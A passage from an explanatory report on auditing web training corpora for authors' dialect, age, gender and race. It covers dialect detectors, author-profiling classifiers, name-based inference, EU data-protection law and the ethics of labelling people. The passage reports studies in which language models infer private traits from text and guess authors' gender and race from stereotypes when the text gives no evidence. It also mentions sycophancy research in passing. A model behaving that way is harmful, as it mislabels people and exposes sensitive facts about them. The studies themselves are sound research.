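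Some AAL speech contains none of the dialect's well-known grammatical features. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, took 100 five-turn excerpts from interviews in which both people were African American and knew each other well. A linguist checked each excerpt for five of these features and found none in 37 of them. Even a perfect detector of those five features would have missed these 37 excerpts, although the conversations were relaxed and the speakers had little reason to change how they spoke.

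Detection is improving. In the same study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash found 98% of the excerpts that had a given feature, and 85% of its detections were correct. The grammar classifier that Deas and colleagues used to study individual features found 70%, and 78% of its detections were correct. Running a language model over billions of pages would be expensive, but an auditor could run one on a random sample to better estimate how much of the text is AAL, though not how many of the writers are Black.

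The premise that Black authors usually write in AAL online is the weakest. Sap and colleagues point out that many African Americans may not use AAL in every context, or at all. Interviewees may shift towards standard forms with a stranger, and web pages are also written for strangers. If the retired nurse with the knee operation is Black and speaks AAL with her sister, her sentence "at seventy-one I heal slowly" still contains no trace of it. A Black journalist's articles follow the newspaper's style guide, and a Black lawyer's website will probably read like any other lawyer's.

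Use of the dialect also varies widely among people who do speak it. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025) reports that the number of AAL features varied greatly across interviews with Black Americans. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar cite research showing that use is more common among people with lower incomes and less education. A dialect count would therefore tend to miss better-off Black writers, who may well publish more web pages.

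Estimating Black authors' share of a corpus from its AAL requires knowing how often they use it. If 0.1% of the pages in a corpus contain AAL and Black authors wrote all of those pages, their share of the corpus is 0.1% divided by the fraction of their pages that contain AAL.

| Black authors' pages that contain AAL | Black authors' share of the corpus |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% |

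The same count could occur whether Black authors were almost absent or wrote a tenth of the corpus. No study has measured the fraction for web pages, so an auditor has no basis for choosing a row. The fraction may also change over time, for example if more Black authors write for employers who expect standard English. A falling AAL count therefore does not necessarily mean that there are fewer Black authors.

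The assumption that AAL text comes from Black authors is also wrong often enough to matter. Some people who use AAL are not Black, as *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) acknowledges, and the advertisers and forum imitators in C4 may not speak it. Language models can also imitate AAL. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) asked three models to write in AAL and found that the results repeated stereotypes about African Americans. If such text reaches the web, a classifier could count it as AAL even though no person wrote it.

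### Why scarcity matters to speakers

One reply is that the concern should be how much AAL the data contains, rather than how many of its authors are Black. People who speak AAL may want to use it with a chatbot, and a model trained on little of it may serve them badly whatever their race. Because this argument doesn't depend on who wrote the text, two of the three premises are no longer needed.

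There is good evidence that models handle AAL differently from standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports that six open-weight models preferred standard English continuations even when the preceding text was in AAL. The preference was strongest with double negatives such as "ain't nobody". De Timmerman and colleagues asked models to write the next turn in their interview excerpts, without mentioning dialect. Between 5.0% and 7.5% of the models' turns contained at least one of the five AAL features, compared with 14% of the speakers' actual next turns.

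It is less certain that scarce training data is the cause. When Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned before answering, it was the best at recognising AAL, so it had evidently learned a good deal about the dialect, yet it produced the least. De Timmerman and colleagues suspect the pretraining data but also point to later training, in which the programs that score a model's answers give AAL lower scores. Separating the two causes would require training otherwise identical models on different amounts of AAL.

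Speakers of AAL also don't necessarily want a model that talks like them. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in mainstream English. A model can understand AAL without imitating it, but to do so it needs examples of how people ordinarily use the dialect. Collecting more of these examples without speakers' consent could expose private conversations. A builder could increase the amount of AAL in the training data much more easily by adding hip hop lyrics, but the model would then learn even more of its AAL from performances.

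## Guessing an author's age, gender or race from names and writing

Most pages contain no AAL features, whoever wrote them. But all prose has a style and many pages have a byline, so an auditor could try to guess the author's age, gender or race from these instead. This approach is attractive because a program can produce a guess for almost any page, but it can do so even when the page contains no evidence of these traits.

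### How author profiling works

Author profiling means inferring characteristics such as age and gender from the way someone writes. Researchers collect texts by people whose characteristics they know and turn each text into a list of features, such as how often each word appears. They then train a classifier to recognise features that are more common in one group. After testing it on authors who were not in the training data, they can apply it to texts by unknown authors.

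Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen (2014), in *Gender Identity and Lexical Variation in Social Media*, built a typical classifier from 9.2 million tweets by 14,464 people in the United States. The features were the 10,000 most common words, including emoticons and punctuation marks. The classifier gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words a person uses, and converts the sum, s, into a probability:

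probability that the author is a woman = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose the retired nurse's post contains "husband", "knitting" and "surgeon", with invented weights of 0.9, 0.6 and −0.3. The weights add up to 1.2, which gives a 77% probability that the author is a woman. A man whose post contained the same three words would get the same probability.

The classifier identified the gender of 88.0% of the people it had not seen. Always answering "man" would have been right for 56%.

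### Blogs, tweets and short essays

Early studies often used blogs because many bloggers gave their age and gender in a profile. Goswami and colleagues achieved one of the best results included in a survey of the field by Peersman, Edwards and colleagues (2022). Their classifier chose the right age band for 80.3% of bloggers and the right gender for 89.2%.

Other kinds of text have been much harder to classify. *Too good to be true?* (van der Vegt, Kleinberg and Gill, 2020) tested classifiers on texts of about 120 words in which 789 British adults wrote down their current thoughts. The participants also reported their own age and gender. The best classifier got the gender right for 64% of the writers, but 64% of them were men, so always answering "man" would have done just as well.

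Its age estimates were wrong by 9.1 years on average. The participants' average age was 37, with a standard deviation of 12.7 years. If their ages followed a bell curve, guessing 37 for everyone would have been wrong by about ten years on average, so using the writing reduced the error by only about a year. The same people also wrote insults aimed at a politician, and on those texts the best classifiers were more accurate on gender (70%) but less accurate on age (wrong by 10.0 years on average).

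One reason for the gap is the amount of text. In *Bleaching Text* (van der Goot, Ljubešić and colleagues, 2018), a classifier identified the gender of 81% of a sample of Dutch Twitter users from 200 tweets each, but only 69% of the same users from 20 tweets each. The table compares gender results from several studies.

| Texts | Amount per author | Gender correct |
|---|---|---|
| US tweets | over 600 tweets | 88% |
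| Dutch tweets | 200 tweets | 81% |
| Dutch tweets | 20 tweets | 69% |
| Tweets | one tweet | 67% |
| Blogs | about 400 words | 72% |
| Essays by British adults | about 120 words | 64% |

Most of the good results depend on plenty of text by the same person, which a web corpus seldom offers. Length does not explain everything, though, since Peersman and colleagues mention a blog study that reached 88.6% with posts of roughly 250 to 330 words.

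Guesses about gender can also be wrong because of an author's topic. Bamman and colleagues sorted Twitter users into groups by vocabulary, without using gender. One group, whose typical words were nearly all names of athletes and sports organisations, was 89% male. Across the sample, men used more names of people, companies and teams than women did, but women in groups that discussed sport, politics or technology used more of them than the average man. A classifier that treats such names as a sign of a male author is therefore partly detecting an interest in sport, and it will misclassify women who share that interest.

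Genre can have the same effect. Bamman and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Herring and Paolillo found that women wrote more diary blogs and men wrote more blogs that linked to other sites. When they compared blogs of the same genre, the gender differences in the types of word they counted disappeared. A classifier trained on a mixture of blogs may therefore have learned to recognise diaries rather than gender, and on a web corpus it would tend to assign diaries to women and product reviews to men.

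A classifier that relies on particular words loses most of its clues when it is applied to another language. Van der Goot and colleagues trained gender classifiers on tweets in one of five languages and tested them on the others. Average accuracy fell from 80.5% within a language to 53.7% across languages, where guessing would give 50%. They then replaced each word with abstract features, such as its length, punctuation and pattern of capital letters. A classifier trained on these features in four languages reached 63.9% on the fifth. Some differences in style carry over between closely related languages, but they are weak evidence about any one person.

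Age classifiers are also limited to the age bands in their training data. In the blog collection described earlier, the oldest band ended at 47. A classifier trained on those bands would have to put the retired nurse, who is 71, with people in their thirties and forties. Even within that collection, one early classifier recognised teenagers well but mistook many bloggers in their thirties for people in their twenties.

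### Authors who do not write as expected

A low error rate could still mislead an auditor if the errors are concentrated among a particular kind of person. Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues (2014) investigated this with an online game in *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard*. Players saw 20 to 40 tweets by one of 200 Dutch Twitter users and guessed the person's age and sex. Annotators had already determined the correct answers from the users' tweets and their profiles on Twitter and other sites. After removing unreliable sessions, the researchers had 41,989 guesses, or about 210 per user.

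Players who made at least seven guesses guessed a user's sex correctly 71% of the time on average, and a classifier based on words was right for 69% of users. The majority's guess was right for 84% of users. More players would probably not have raised that figure much, because the other 16% wrote in a way that most players associated with the opposite sex.

One Twitter user in a study by Nguyen and colleagues was a 16-year-old boy whose tweets included hearts and "loveyou". Of the 181 players who saw his tweets, 77% thought he was a girl. He mostly exchanged messages with female friends, and the researchers suggest that he may have adapted his style to theirs.

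Bamman and colleagues found the same link on a larger scale. They treated two people as connected if each had publicly addressed the other, with at least two weeks between the messages. On average, 58% of a woman's connections were women. The share was 77% for the tenth of women whose language the classifier scored as most typical of women, and 40% for the least typical tenth. For men, the share of male connections ranged from 78% in the most typical tenth to 49% in the least typical.

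People can also change their style on purpose. In their survey of language and social groups, Nguyen and colleagues point out that a woman may play down her gender in some situations by writing in a way that readers associate with men. A classifier would then be least able to identify women in the settings where they prefer not to stand out.

These classifiers therefore find people who write the way others expect their group to write. This matters even if the total is right. In the Dutch game, the majority of players classed 102 of the 200 users as female, the true number. But 16 of them were men, so 16 women were missing. An auditor who read the "female" accounts would see the boy with the hearts but miss the women whose tweets most players thought were written by men. The women in the collection would appear more alike and more stereotypical than they were.

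The risk may be greater for older women. Players disagreed more about the sex of older women than of younger ones, and they often underestimated older users' ages. An audit that looks for women over 65 needs to guess both sex and age correctly.

Stereotypes can also enter through the training labels. Bamman and colleagues describe an earlier study that identified male and female authors by their links to fraternities, sororities and hygiene products. Its classifier may have learned how sorority members write, which is a poor guide to how other women, such as retired nurses, write.

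### Names and surnames

If a page has a byline, an auditor can look up the name instead of analysing the style. Bamman and colleagues did this to label the gender of users in their training data. They used US Social Security Administration records to count the men and women with each first name, then assigned each user the more common gender for their name. The method looks very reliable, since half of the users had a name that belonged to one gender at least 99.6% of the time.

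The researchers kept only users with one of about 9,000 first names that each occurred more than 1,000 times in the records. This rule probably excluded many immigrants and their children, whose names may be common elsewhere but rare in the United States. No one asked the users their gender, so the classifier's 88.0% accuracy measures how often it agreed with the gender inferred from their names.

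The same name can also suggest different genders in different countries. Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in the United States, so the auditor needs to know which country's records to use. Birth records that list the year can also give a rough idea of age, because names go in and out of fashion. But if a name was popular for thirty years, the auditor can't use it to tell a 50-year-old from a 70-year-old.

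Surnames are a common proxy for race in the United States. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 American authors who share three surnames, and the auditor has a table showing the racial make-up of the people with each name. The simplest rule is to give everyone the most common label for their surname. (The figures are invented.)

| Surname | White | Black | Asian | Label given to all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
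| A | 600 | 200 | 0 | White |
| B | 40 | 60 | 0 | Black |
| C | 5 | 0 | 95 | Asian |
| All | 645 | 260 | 95 | |

This rule is right for 755 of the 1,000 authors. It correctly labels 93% of the white authors and all of the Asian authors, but only 23% of the Black authors. The auditor would report that Black authors made up 10% of the corpus instead of the true 26%. The example is extreme, but the problem is real because many Black and white Americans share surnames.

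The auditor can avoid this error by adding up probabilities instead of assigning labels. Each author with surname A counts as 75% white and 25% Black, and the total for Black authors is 800 × 0.25 + 100 × 0.6, or 260, which is correct. This works only if people who write web pages have the same racial mix as everyone else with their surname. If Black people named A were less likely than white people named A to have a website, the estimate would be too high. Probabilities also do not identify which pages Black authors wrote, so the auditor could not use them to read and compare the groups' pages.

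In *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023) compared what several commonly used tools guessed from the names of nearly 20,000 authors of social science articles with how those people described themselves. The tools misclassified some groups substantially more often than others.

Academic articles have bylines with full names, but web authors may use a pseudonym or only an initial. A program that searches the extracted text for a byline may also pick up the wrong name, such as that of a surgeon mentioned in a nurse's post.

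### Language models as guessers

A language model can make these guesses without a specially prepared training set if the user supplies a text and asks about its author. In the first large test, reported in *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight characteristics, including age, sex and location. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was right 85.5% of the time overall, 97.8% for sex and 78.3% for age.

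The models could use knowledge as well as style. GPT-4 inferred that a commuter who complained about waiting for a "hook turn" lived in Melbourne, where drivers often make this manoeuvre. When a commercial anonymisation tool removed explicit references to places, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. Staab and colleagues regard such inferences as a threat to privacy.

GPT-4 would probably have scored much lower on ordinary web pages. The researchers took the comments from 381 forums, which they chose because people were likely to reveal personal details there. They labelled whatever details they could work out, and scored the models only on labels of which they were at least "quite certain". They had such a label for sex in 279 of the 520 profiles and for age in only 120. The labels were the researchers' judgments rather than the users' own reports, so if a researcher and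 GPT-4 had both mistaken a boy for a girl, the test would have counted GPT-4's answer as correct.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) later compared models' guesses with people's own reports in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*. They gave two OpenAI models that could browse the web, GPT-4o and o3, only the Twitter usernames of 1,384 people who had taken part in a 2018 survey. Gender was the easiest characteristic to infer. Accuracy was above 50% for every characteristic, except when o3 guessed political orientation.

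For age, 50% accuracy is easy to reach. The models chose from four bands, one of which ran from 25 to 64, and the median age in the original survey was 33, so always choosing that band would almost certainly have been right more than half the time. The band is also too wide to show whether a model can tell a 30-year-old from a 60-year-old.

Alizadeh and colleagues also created 48 artificial accounts, 21 of which Twitter suspended. The models still guessed the characteristics of the suspended accounts' owners, although only a name and a profile picture were visible. They guessed gender about as accurately for these accounts as for the active ones, so the researchers concluded that the models relied mainly on names. The sample was small, but it suggests that asking a language model about a page with a byline may be much like looking up the name in a table, with the same uneven errors, except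 that the auditor has no table to inspect.

### Guesses without evidence

Text without a name or any other clue is a harder test of whether a model avoids guessing. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) collected 212 questions that gave no indication of who had asked them, such as "What should I know before going on a cruise?" They asked 18 models to infer the asker's gender, race, social status, location and education. The correct answer was always that the question did not contain enough information.

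GPT-5 nearly always declined to guess, while GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed nearly every time. Across the models, most guesses were male, white, urban, well-off and highly educated. In one reply to a question about a cruise, the model described the author as a white, well-off, educated woman from a city, on the grounds that women plan their holidays in advance.

The models' guesses about gender differed widely for the same questions. The table is based on question counts from a follow-up analysis by Panda and colleagues, which grouped the questions by the gender each model had inferred.

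| Model | Male | Female | Female share of guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 157 | 53 | 25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 105 | 64 | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57 | 82 | 59% |

An auditor who used these models to estimate what share of the questions women wrote would report 25%, 38% or 59%, depending on the model, and none of these figures would measure the authors' gender.

Telling the models not to guess without evidence almost eliminated their guesses about gender and race. An auditor should therefore always allow "unknown" as an answer and report how often the model gives it.

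Some researchers also require two models to agree. In *Polarization by Default*, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) had two small open-weight models read the profile descriptions and posts of 279 Twitter authors. They told the models to answer "unknown" unless the evidence was explicit or strongly implied, and recorded "unknown" if the two still disagreed after reading extra posts. The procedure labeled gender for 86.4% of the Twitter authors, political leaning for 63.4%, and racial or ethnic minority status for 51.6%.

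Requiring the two models to agree removes errors only if they make different ones. If each is wrong about 20% of authors and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about only 4%. But if they rely on the same stereotypes, they will be wrong about the same people. The results of the Dutch Twitter game can be used to check for this, because they include how often the players' majority agreed with the classifier.

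| | Users | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Players' majority alone | 200 | 168 (84%) |
| Majority and classifier agree | 148 | 127 (86%) |

Requiring people and the word-based classifier to agree would have left 52 users without a label and raised accuracy by only about two percentage points. Both methods misclassified the same 21 users, compared with about 10 expected if their errors were unrelated. Two language models trained on much of the same web text are more alike than people and a word-based classifier, so they may well share even more of their errors.

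The minority labels in Pagan and colleagues are also open to doubt. The models labelled 46.6% of the pool as non-minority and 5.0% as minority. Writers rarely mention that they are white, so it is hard to see what explicit evidence could support so many "no" answers. The models may have treated silence about race as a sign that the author was white. If both did, the agreement rule would not have caught it. The researchers did not verify the labels and regard their results on minority status as exploratory.

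### Missed cues and absent cues

Better models will make some of these errors less common. A model may miss a cue because it hasn't learned that "hook turn" suggests Melbourne, or because it overlooks a mention of grandchildren. Models have improved on both counts. GPT-4 could already use the comments alone to infer some characteristics that the researchers had identified only from the forum's name.

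A model can only infer an author's age from cues in the text. Staab and colleagues studied 520 Reddit profiles, 120 of which had an age label that the researchers were reasonably certain of. GPT-4 guessed 94 of these correctly (78.3%), so a perfect model would have gained another 26. It might also have found ages that the researchers had missed, but many of the remaining 400 profiles probably contained too few cues. Each profile had about 11 comments from forums chosen because people reveal personal details there, and a typical web page about carburettors would contain fewer cues.

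Web corpora normally lack photographs of authors, and even with photographs, people do not always agree on someone's age or gender. In *Demographic Inference and Representative Population Estimates from Multilingual Social Media Data* (Wang, Hale and colleagues, 2019), paid workers judged the age and gender of Twitter users from their names, profile descriptions and pictures. The workers' agreement was 0.81 out of 1 for gender but only 0.57 for age band.

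Before guessing an author's group, an auditor can check whether the page gives any basis for a guess. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to do this for Reddit posts in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*. The model rated how easily a reader could infer the author's gender, education, income, marital status or politics as "stated", "clear", "probable", "weak" or "none", and quoted the phrase that revealed the trait. The researchers wanted posts that did not reveal these traits, so they kept those rated "weak" or "none". An auditor could do the opposite and label only pages rated "stated" or "clear".

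When three people checked the ratings on 160 posts, the model's ratings matched the majority's in 89.6% of cases. The model missed 75 cases in which the people thought they could infer the characteristic, and flagged only eight in which they did not. Missed cues are safer for an auditor than false ones, because they produce an "unknown" instead of an invented label. But the authors labeled "unknown" will still not be a random sample.

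If a page has no cues about who wrote it, the best possible guess is the most common group among people who write such pages. For a page that reads "The bus was late again", making that guess about gender requires knowing what share of such pages women write, which is the kind of figure the audit is meant to measure.

### Auditing web text with a model trained on it

A language model fills this gap with assumptions learned from its training data, much of which is web text. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 pages. The author's gender is clear on 300 of them, and women wrote 120 of these. The model labels most of the other 700 pages as written by men and 25% of them, or 175, as written by women. Its estimate for the whole corpus is then 295 pages by women, or 29.5%.

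| Women's true share of the 700 unclear pages | Women's true share of the corpus | Share reported |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 29.5% |
| 25% | 29.5% | 29.5% |
| 50% | 47% | 29.5% |

The reported share is the same in every row because it depends on the model's assumption about the unclear pages, not on who wrote them. If the corpus builders replaced all 700 unclear pages with equally unclear pages by women, the reported share would not change.

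The assumption may come from an imbalance in earlier corpora. Web documents with "he" outnumber those with "she" by about two to one, and a model trained on them could learn to guess that authors are male. An audit using that model would then seem to confirm that men wrote most of the web. Panda and colleagues attribute the guesses they studied to population patterns that the models learned in training. This cannot be the whole explanation, since Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed "female" more often than "male" and GPT-5 rarely guessed. Later training evidently changes these assumptions too, so two versions of a model could give different shares of women authors for the same corpus.

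Guessing an author's group from their writing also causes a problem when an auditor wants to compare what different groups write. If a classifier assigns pages about football to men, the audit will find that women seldom write about football, however many women do. Bamman and colleagues call such analysis "a house of mirrors", because it can only find evidence for the assumption it started with. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by inferring age and gender from users' profiles rather than their tweets. An auditor could likewise take the label from a site's "about" page and study its other pages.

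The circularity is weaker when the model reports evidence instead of guessing. A model asked to quote any sentence in which the author states her age can return the nurse's "at seventy-one I heal slowly" without relying on assumptions about how 71-year-olds usually write. Older and younger authors may still state their age at different rates, as with other self-descriptions. But a person can check that the quotation refers to the author and not to someone else on the page.

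## Whether labelling people is lawful and acceptable

In the post about her knee, the nurse gives her age and mentions her husband. Few people would mind a stranger noting their age, but her operation is a fact about her health, and her mention of a husband hints at her sexual orientation. An auditor needs facts of this kind to find out whether a filter removes more pages by disabled or gay people. Recording such facts for millions of authors creates a new list of people who never agreed to be on it, and some of the entries will be wrong.

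### What practitioners have to work with

*What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 38 people who worked on algorithmic fairness or related policies, mostly at US technology companies. Almost all described limited access to demographic data as a significant barrier. Companies that collected their own data nearly always had people's age and gender. Few practitioners had data on race unless they worked in employment, healthcare or parts of finance.

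Much of the caution came from legal teams. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, shaped their decisions even in the United States. Some participants also described a fear that a company would risk lawsuits if it discovered discrimination and had no plan to fix it.

Teams therefore tended to test what they could. One participant's team put gender first "because we can do something about that". Another participant, who worked in finance, said that regulators did not enforce rules against discrimination by sexuality because they understood that the data was hard to get.

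Some teams guessed missing demographic data, for example by predicting the gender of a text's author. One participant's organisation would not infer race or sexual orientation without people's fully informed consent. Other participants suggested that an estimate for a whole dataset, such as the percentage of women in it, might avoid the problem. But for a web corpus, such an estimate usually starts with a guess about each page, so whether it avoids the problem depends largely on what the team does with those guesses.

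### Sensitive attributes in EU law

The GDPR covers information about identifiable living people, even if they published it themselves. A personal blog post stored with its URL is usually covered. Anyone who processes such information needs a legal basis under Article 6, such as consent or a legitimate interest. Article 9 also bans processing "special categories" of data, with a list of exceptions. The categories are racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify a person. Age, gender and region are not on the list, which helps explain why the practitioners had data on them more often than on race.

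The ban also covers facts that someone could infer. In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the Court of Justice of the EU considered a Lithuanian rule that required an ethics commission to publish declarations of interests online, including the names of spouses and partners. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the court ruled that data belongs to a special category if someone could infer a sensitive fact from it by comparison or deduction. The name of a man's spouse can reveal his sexual orientation, and so can the words "my husband" on a blog.

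In a 2023 judgment about Meta's data collection, the court added that the ban applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. An auditor therefore can't argue that a classifier is too inaccurate to reveal anything. Guessing from a named author's surname that she is Black would fall under the ban. A dialect score is less clear-cut because it measures vocabulary, but an auditor who uses it as a stand-in for the author's race is making the kind of deduction the court described.

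Four of the exceptions could matter for a corpus:

- **Explicit consent** is impractical for millions of strangers.
- **Data that people have manifestly made public themselves** probably includes the nurse's remark about her knee. It does not include a guess about her, or what somebody else wrote about her.
- **Research and statistics** qualify only if EU or national law provides for them, with safeguards.
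- **Substantial public interest** also needs a basis in EU or national law.

Even when someone has disclosed a trait publicly, the law may restrict the use of other data about it. In 2024 the court held that a man's remark about his sexual orientation at a public event did not allow Meta to process other data about his orientation, collected elsewhere, for personalised advertising. By the same reasoning, an auditor should be wary of treating a blogger's statement that he is gay as permission to analyse the rest of his writing for further signs of his orientation.

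The EU is also considering changes to the GDPR. A document from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, describes a proposed exception for sensitive data in AI development. It would apply only where a developer does not aim to process such data but some remains anyway. That condition fits an ordinary web corpus, which inevitably contains posts about people's operations and marriages, but not a team that sets out to label authors by religion.

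The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026. They wanted to keep the existing definition of personal data, as White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The privacy group noyb protested in *AI* (2026) that the member states' text would presume companies have a legitimate interest in using personal data for AI. The member states still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the existing rules still apply in December 2026.

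### The AI Act's allowance for detecting bias

The EU's AI Act of 2024 originally let only providers of high-risk AI systems, such as tools that screen job applicants, process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. A provider is, roughly, the organisation that develops a system or model and puts it on the market. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced this rule with a new Article 4a, which extends the permission to providers of other AI systems and models, including general-purpose language models, and to deployers, the organisations that use AI systems.

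For these newly included organisations, the processing must be strictly necessary to detect or correct biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Six further conditions apply. The right-hand column gives their likely consequences for a team that labels a corpus.

| Condition | Likely consequence |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | The team has to consider invented texts first. |
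| Limits on re-use, strong security and measures such as pseudonymisation | The team stores labels separately from names and URLs. |
| Strict, documented control of access | Only authorised staff can see the labels. |
| No transfer to or access by other parties | The team can't publish the labels, and sending them to an outside contractor would be risky. |
| Deletion once the team has corrected the bias or the retention period ends | Nobody can recheck the labels later. |
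| A written explanation of why the processing was necessary | The team records why other data would not do. |

Article 4a permits this work but does not require it. It also leaves out some of the people most likely to audit a corpus. A group that publishes a corpus but no model seems to be neither a provider nor a deployer. The Act also does not apply to systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that this exclusion remains. Academic auditors would probably have to rely instead on the GDPR's research exception, whose terms differ between countries.

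It is also uncertain whether a small share of pages by some group counts as the required kind of bias. A team that only wants to complete a datasheet would have a weak case, while a team investigating why a model gives worse medical answers to one ethnic group would have a stronger one. The EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping the scope of such processing clearly limited, in an opinion reported by the National Law Review. Labelling a whole corpus is hard to justify by that standard if a sample would answer the question.

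### What developers must disclose

The AI Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request. Under Annex XI, the documentation must include where the training data came from, how the provider selected and filtered it, its main characteristics and, "where applicable", methods to detect identifiable biases. A provider could therefore describe how it tested for bias without giving any group's share of the data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from this requirement unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, but they must still publish a summary of the training content.

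California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post information about their training data online. The 12 required items include the sources of the data, the number of data points, whether the data includes personal information, and how the developer cleaned it, but not its demographic composition. Developers must describe the types of labels in labelled datasets, so a company that had added race labels to its corpus would probably have to disclose that it had done so, but not the share of pages with each label.

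Neither law gives a developer much reason to count groups. A company that has never counted them can comply with both, and it avoids the legal and public relations risks that the practitioners described.

### The case against labelling

Labelling people can be lawful without being acceptable. Rostamzadeh and colleagues point out, citing earlier work, that the GDPR and California's privacy law focus on notice, consent and deletion, and leave open whether collecting the data was ethical.

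A correct label can be more dangerous than a wrong one. Same-sex relations are a crime in more than 60 countries. A man who mentions his boyfriend once on a model railway forum has in a sense made the fact public, but his employer is unlikely to find the post. A file that lists the post's URL beside the word "gay" makes it easy to find him and everyone else with the same label.

An incorrect label can also do harm. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, write that people may feel distress and rejection when a system misidentifies them, and that systems that treat gender as visible from outside are a particular problem for trans and non-binary people. How much this matters for a corpus depends on what happens to the labels. A trans woman whom a program labels as male will probably never know if the team deletes the file of labels the next day, but if the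 team publishes it, anyone can look up her blog in it and find the label.

People also tend to find new uses for labels. Andrus and Villeneuve cite PATTERN, a US government tool for assessing prisoners' risk of reoffending and guiding their rehabilitation. In March 2020 the Bureau of Prisons began using it to help decide whom to move to home confinement during the pandemic, although nobody had collected the data for that purpose. US immigration authorities have bought mobile phone location data to model the movements of undocumented immigrants. Data about some people can thus help track others who never shared any. Someone could likewise use a set of labelled pages to train a classifier that finds members of the same group elsewhere.

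People may write less if they learn that they are being labelled. When users of the dating app Grindr learned that it had shared their HIV status with analytics firms, far fewer of them disclosed their status. If web authors came to expect similar treatment, an audit meant to reveal groups missing from the data could make those groups harder to find.

### The case for labelling

If nobody measures a disparity, those responsible can overlook it. Andrus and Villeneuve describe how US states and local authorities often left race out of their early COVID-19 records, which hid the greater danger to Black, Indigenous and Latino people until the data improved. The finance worker described a similar case, in which rules on sexuality went unenforced and people had legal protection that they could not use.

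Measuring unequal treatment can also help reduce it. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025) describes how researchers showed that Facebook's software delivered job and housing ads unevenly by gender and race, even when advertisers targeted everyone equally. That research was a starting point for a US government lawsuit against Meta, Facebook's owner. In a 2022 settlement, Meta agreed to introduce a system that reduces these differences.

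This is better evidence for measuring race than for guessing it. Such audits have mainly taken demographic data from public voter lists, which include race in a few US states. Imana and colleagues found that when auditors must infer race instead, they can miss a real difference if they ignore errors in the inference. A corpus audit with poor labels could therefore expose people to the risks of labelling and then wrongly report no problem.

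Much of the disagreement is about what organisations would do with the count. Andrus and Villeneuve worry that a company could collect sensitive data, choose its own definition of fairness and declare success without improving anything for the people concerned. Andrus and colleagues recommend that organisations set a clear goal and give the relevant teams the power to achieve it before they collect the data. The builders of a corpus could, for example, state in advance how large a difference between groups would lead them to change a filter. An audit that could not change any decision would put the people who wrote the text at risk for no benefit.

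### What each safeguard protects

Auditors can reduce the risks in several ways, each of which addresses only some of them.

| Safeguard | Main protection | Remaining risk | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report only totals | Readers cannot look up an individual | The team still holds the labels; small totals can identify people | Less detail about small groups |
| Label a small sample | Most authors never receive a label | The sampled authors still do | Wide margins of error for rare groups |
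| Never release the labels | Outsiders cannot reuse them | Leaks, court orders and reuse by the team itself | Others cannot check the work |
| Extract only stated facts | Fewer false labels | It gathers scattered statements in one place | Most authors remain unlabelled |
| Involve the groups concerned | Members have a say in categories and uses | Participants cannot consent for everyone else | Time and money |

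Large totals are safer to publish than small ones. Suppose a team publishes the number of gay authors on each website every month. If the number for one site falls from 13 to 12 just after a blogger deletes his pages, readers can guess that he was counted as gay. One remedy, differential privacy, adds random noise so that nobody can tell whether any one person is in the data. Noise of about ten people would barely affect a total of 100,000, but it would make a total of 12 useless. Strong protection therefore removes information about the smallest groups, which are often the reason for the audit.

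Keeping the labels private offers little protection if the team releases its classifier. Many corpora are public, so anyone could run the classifier on the same pages and recreate the labels. Teams that normally publish their code for openness would need to make an exception for the classifier.

Sampling is probably the best compromise between protecting authors and learning about the data. Labelling 2,500 pages instead of 10 million exposes one author for every 4,000 the full project would expose, though it reveals little about small groups.

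Extracting stated facts avoids most of the errors that come from guessing, but a statement on a page can be out of date or someone else's claim about the author. AboutMe leaves out race and gender, partly to avoid mislabelling people.

Anonymity and encryption do not give people any say in the categories or in what is done with their data. Andrus and Villeneuve therefore favour arrangements such as data cooperatives, in which people pool their data and decide together how others may use it. They point to Indigenous tribes that led their own data collection and rejected "blood quantum", an outside standard that defines membership by ancestry. Web authors have no comparable organisation, so a corpus team would have to recruit participants, who might not be typical of their group.

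### Sexual orientation on 10 million pages

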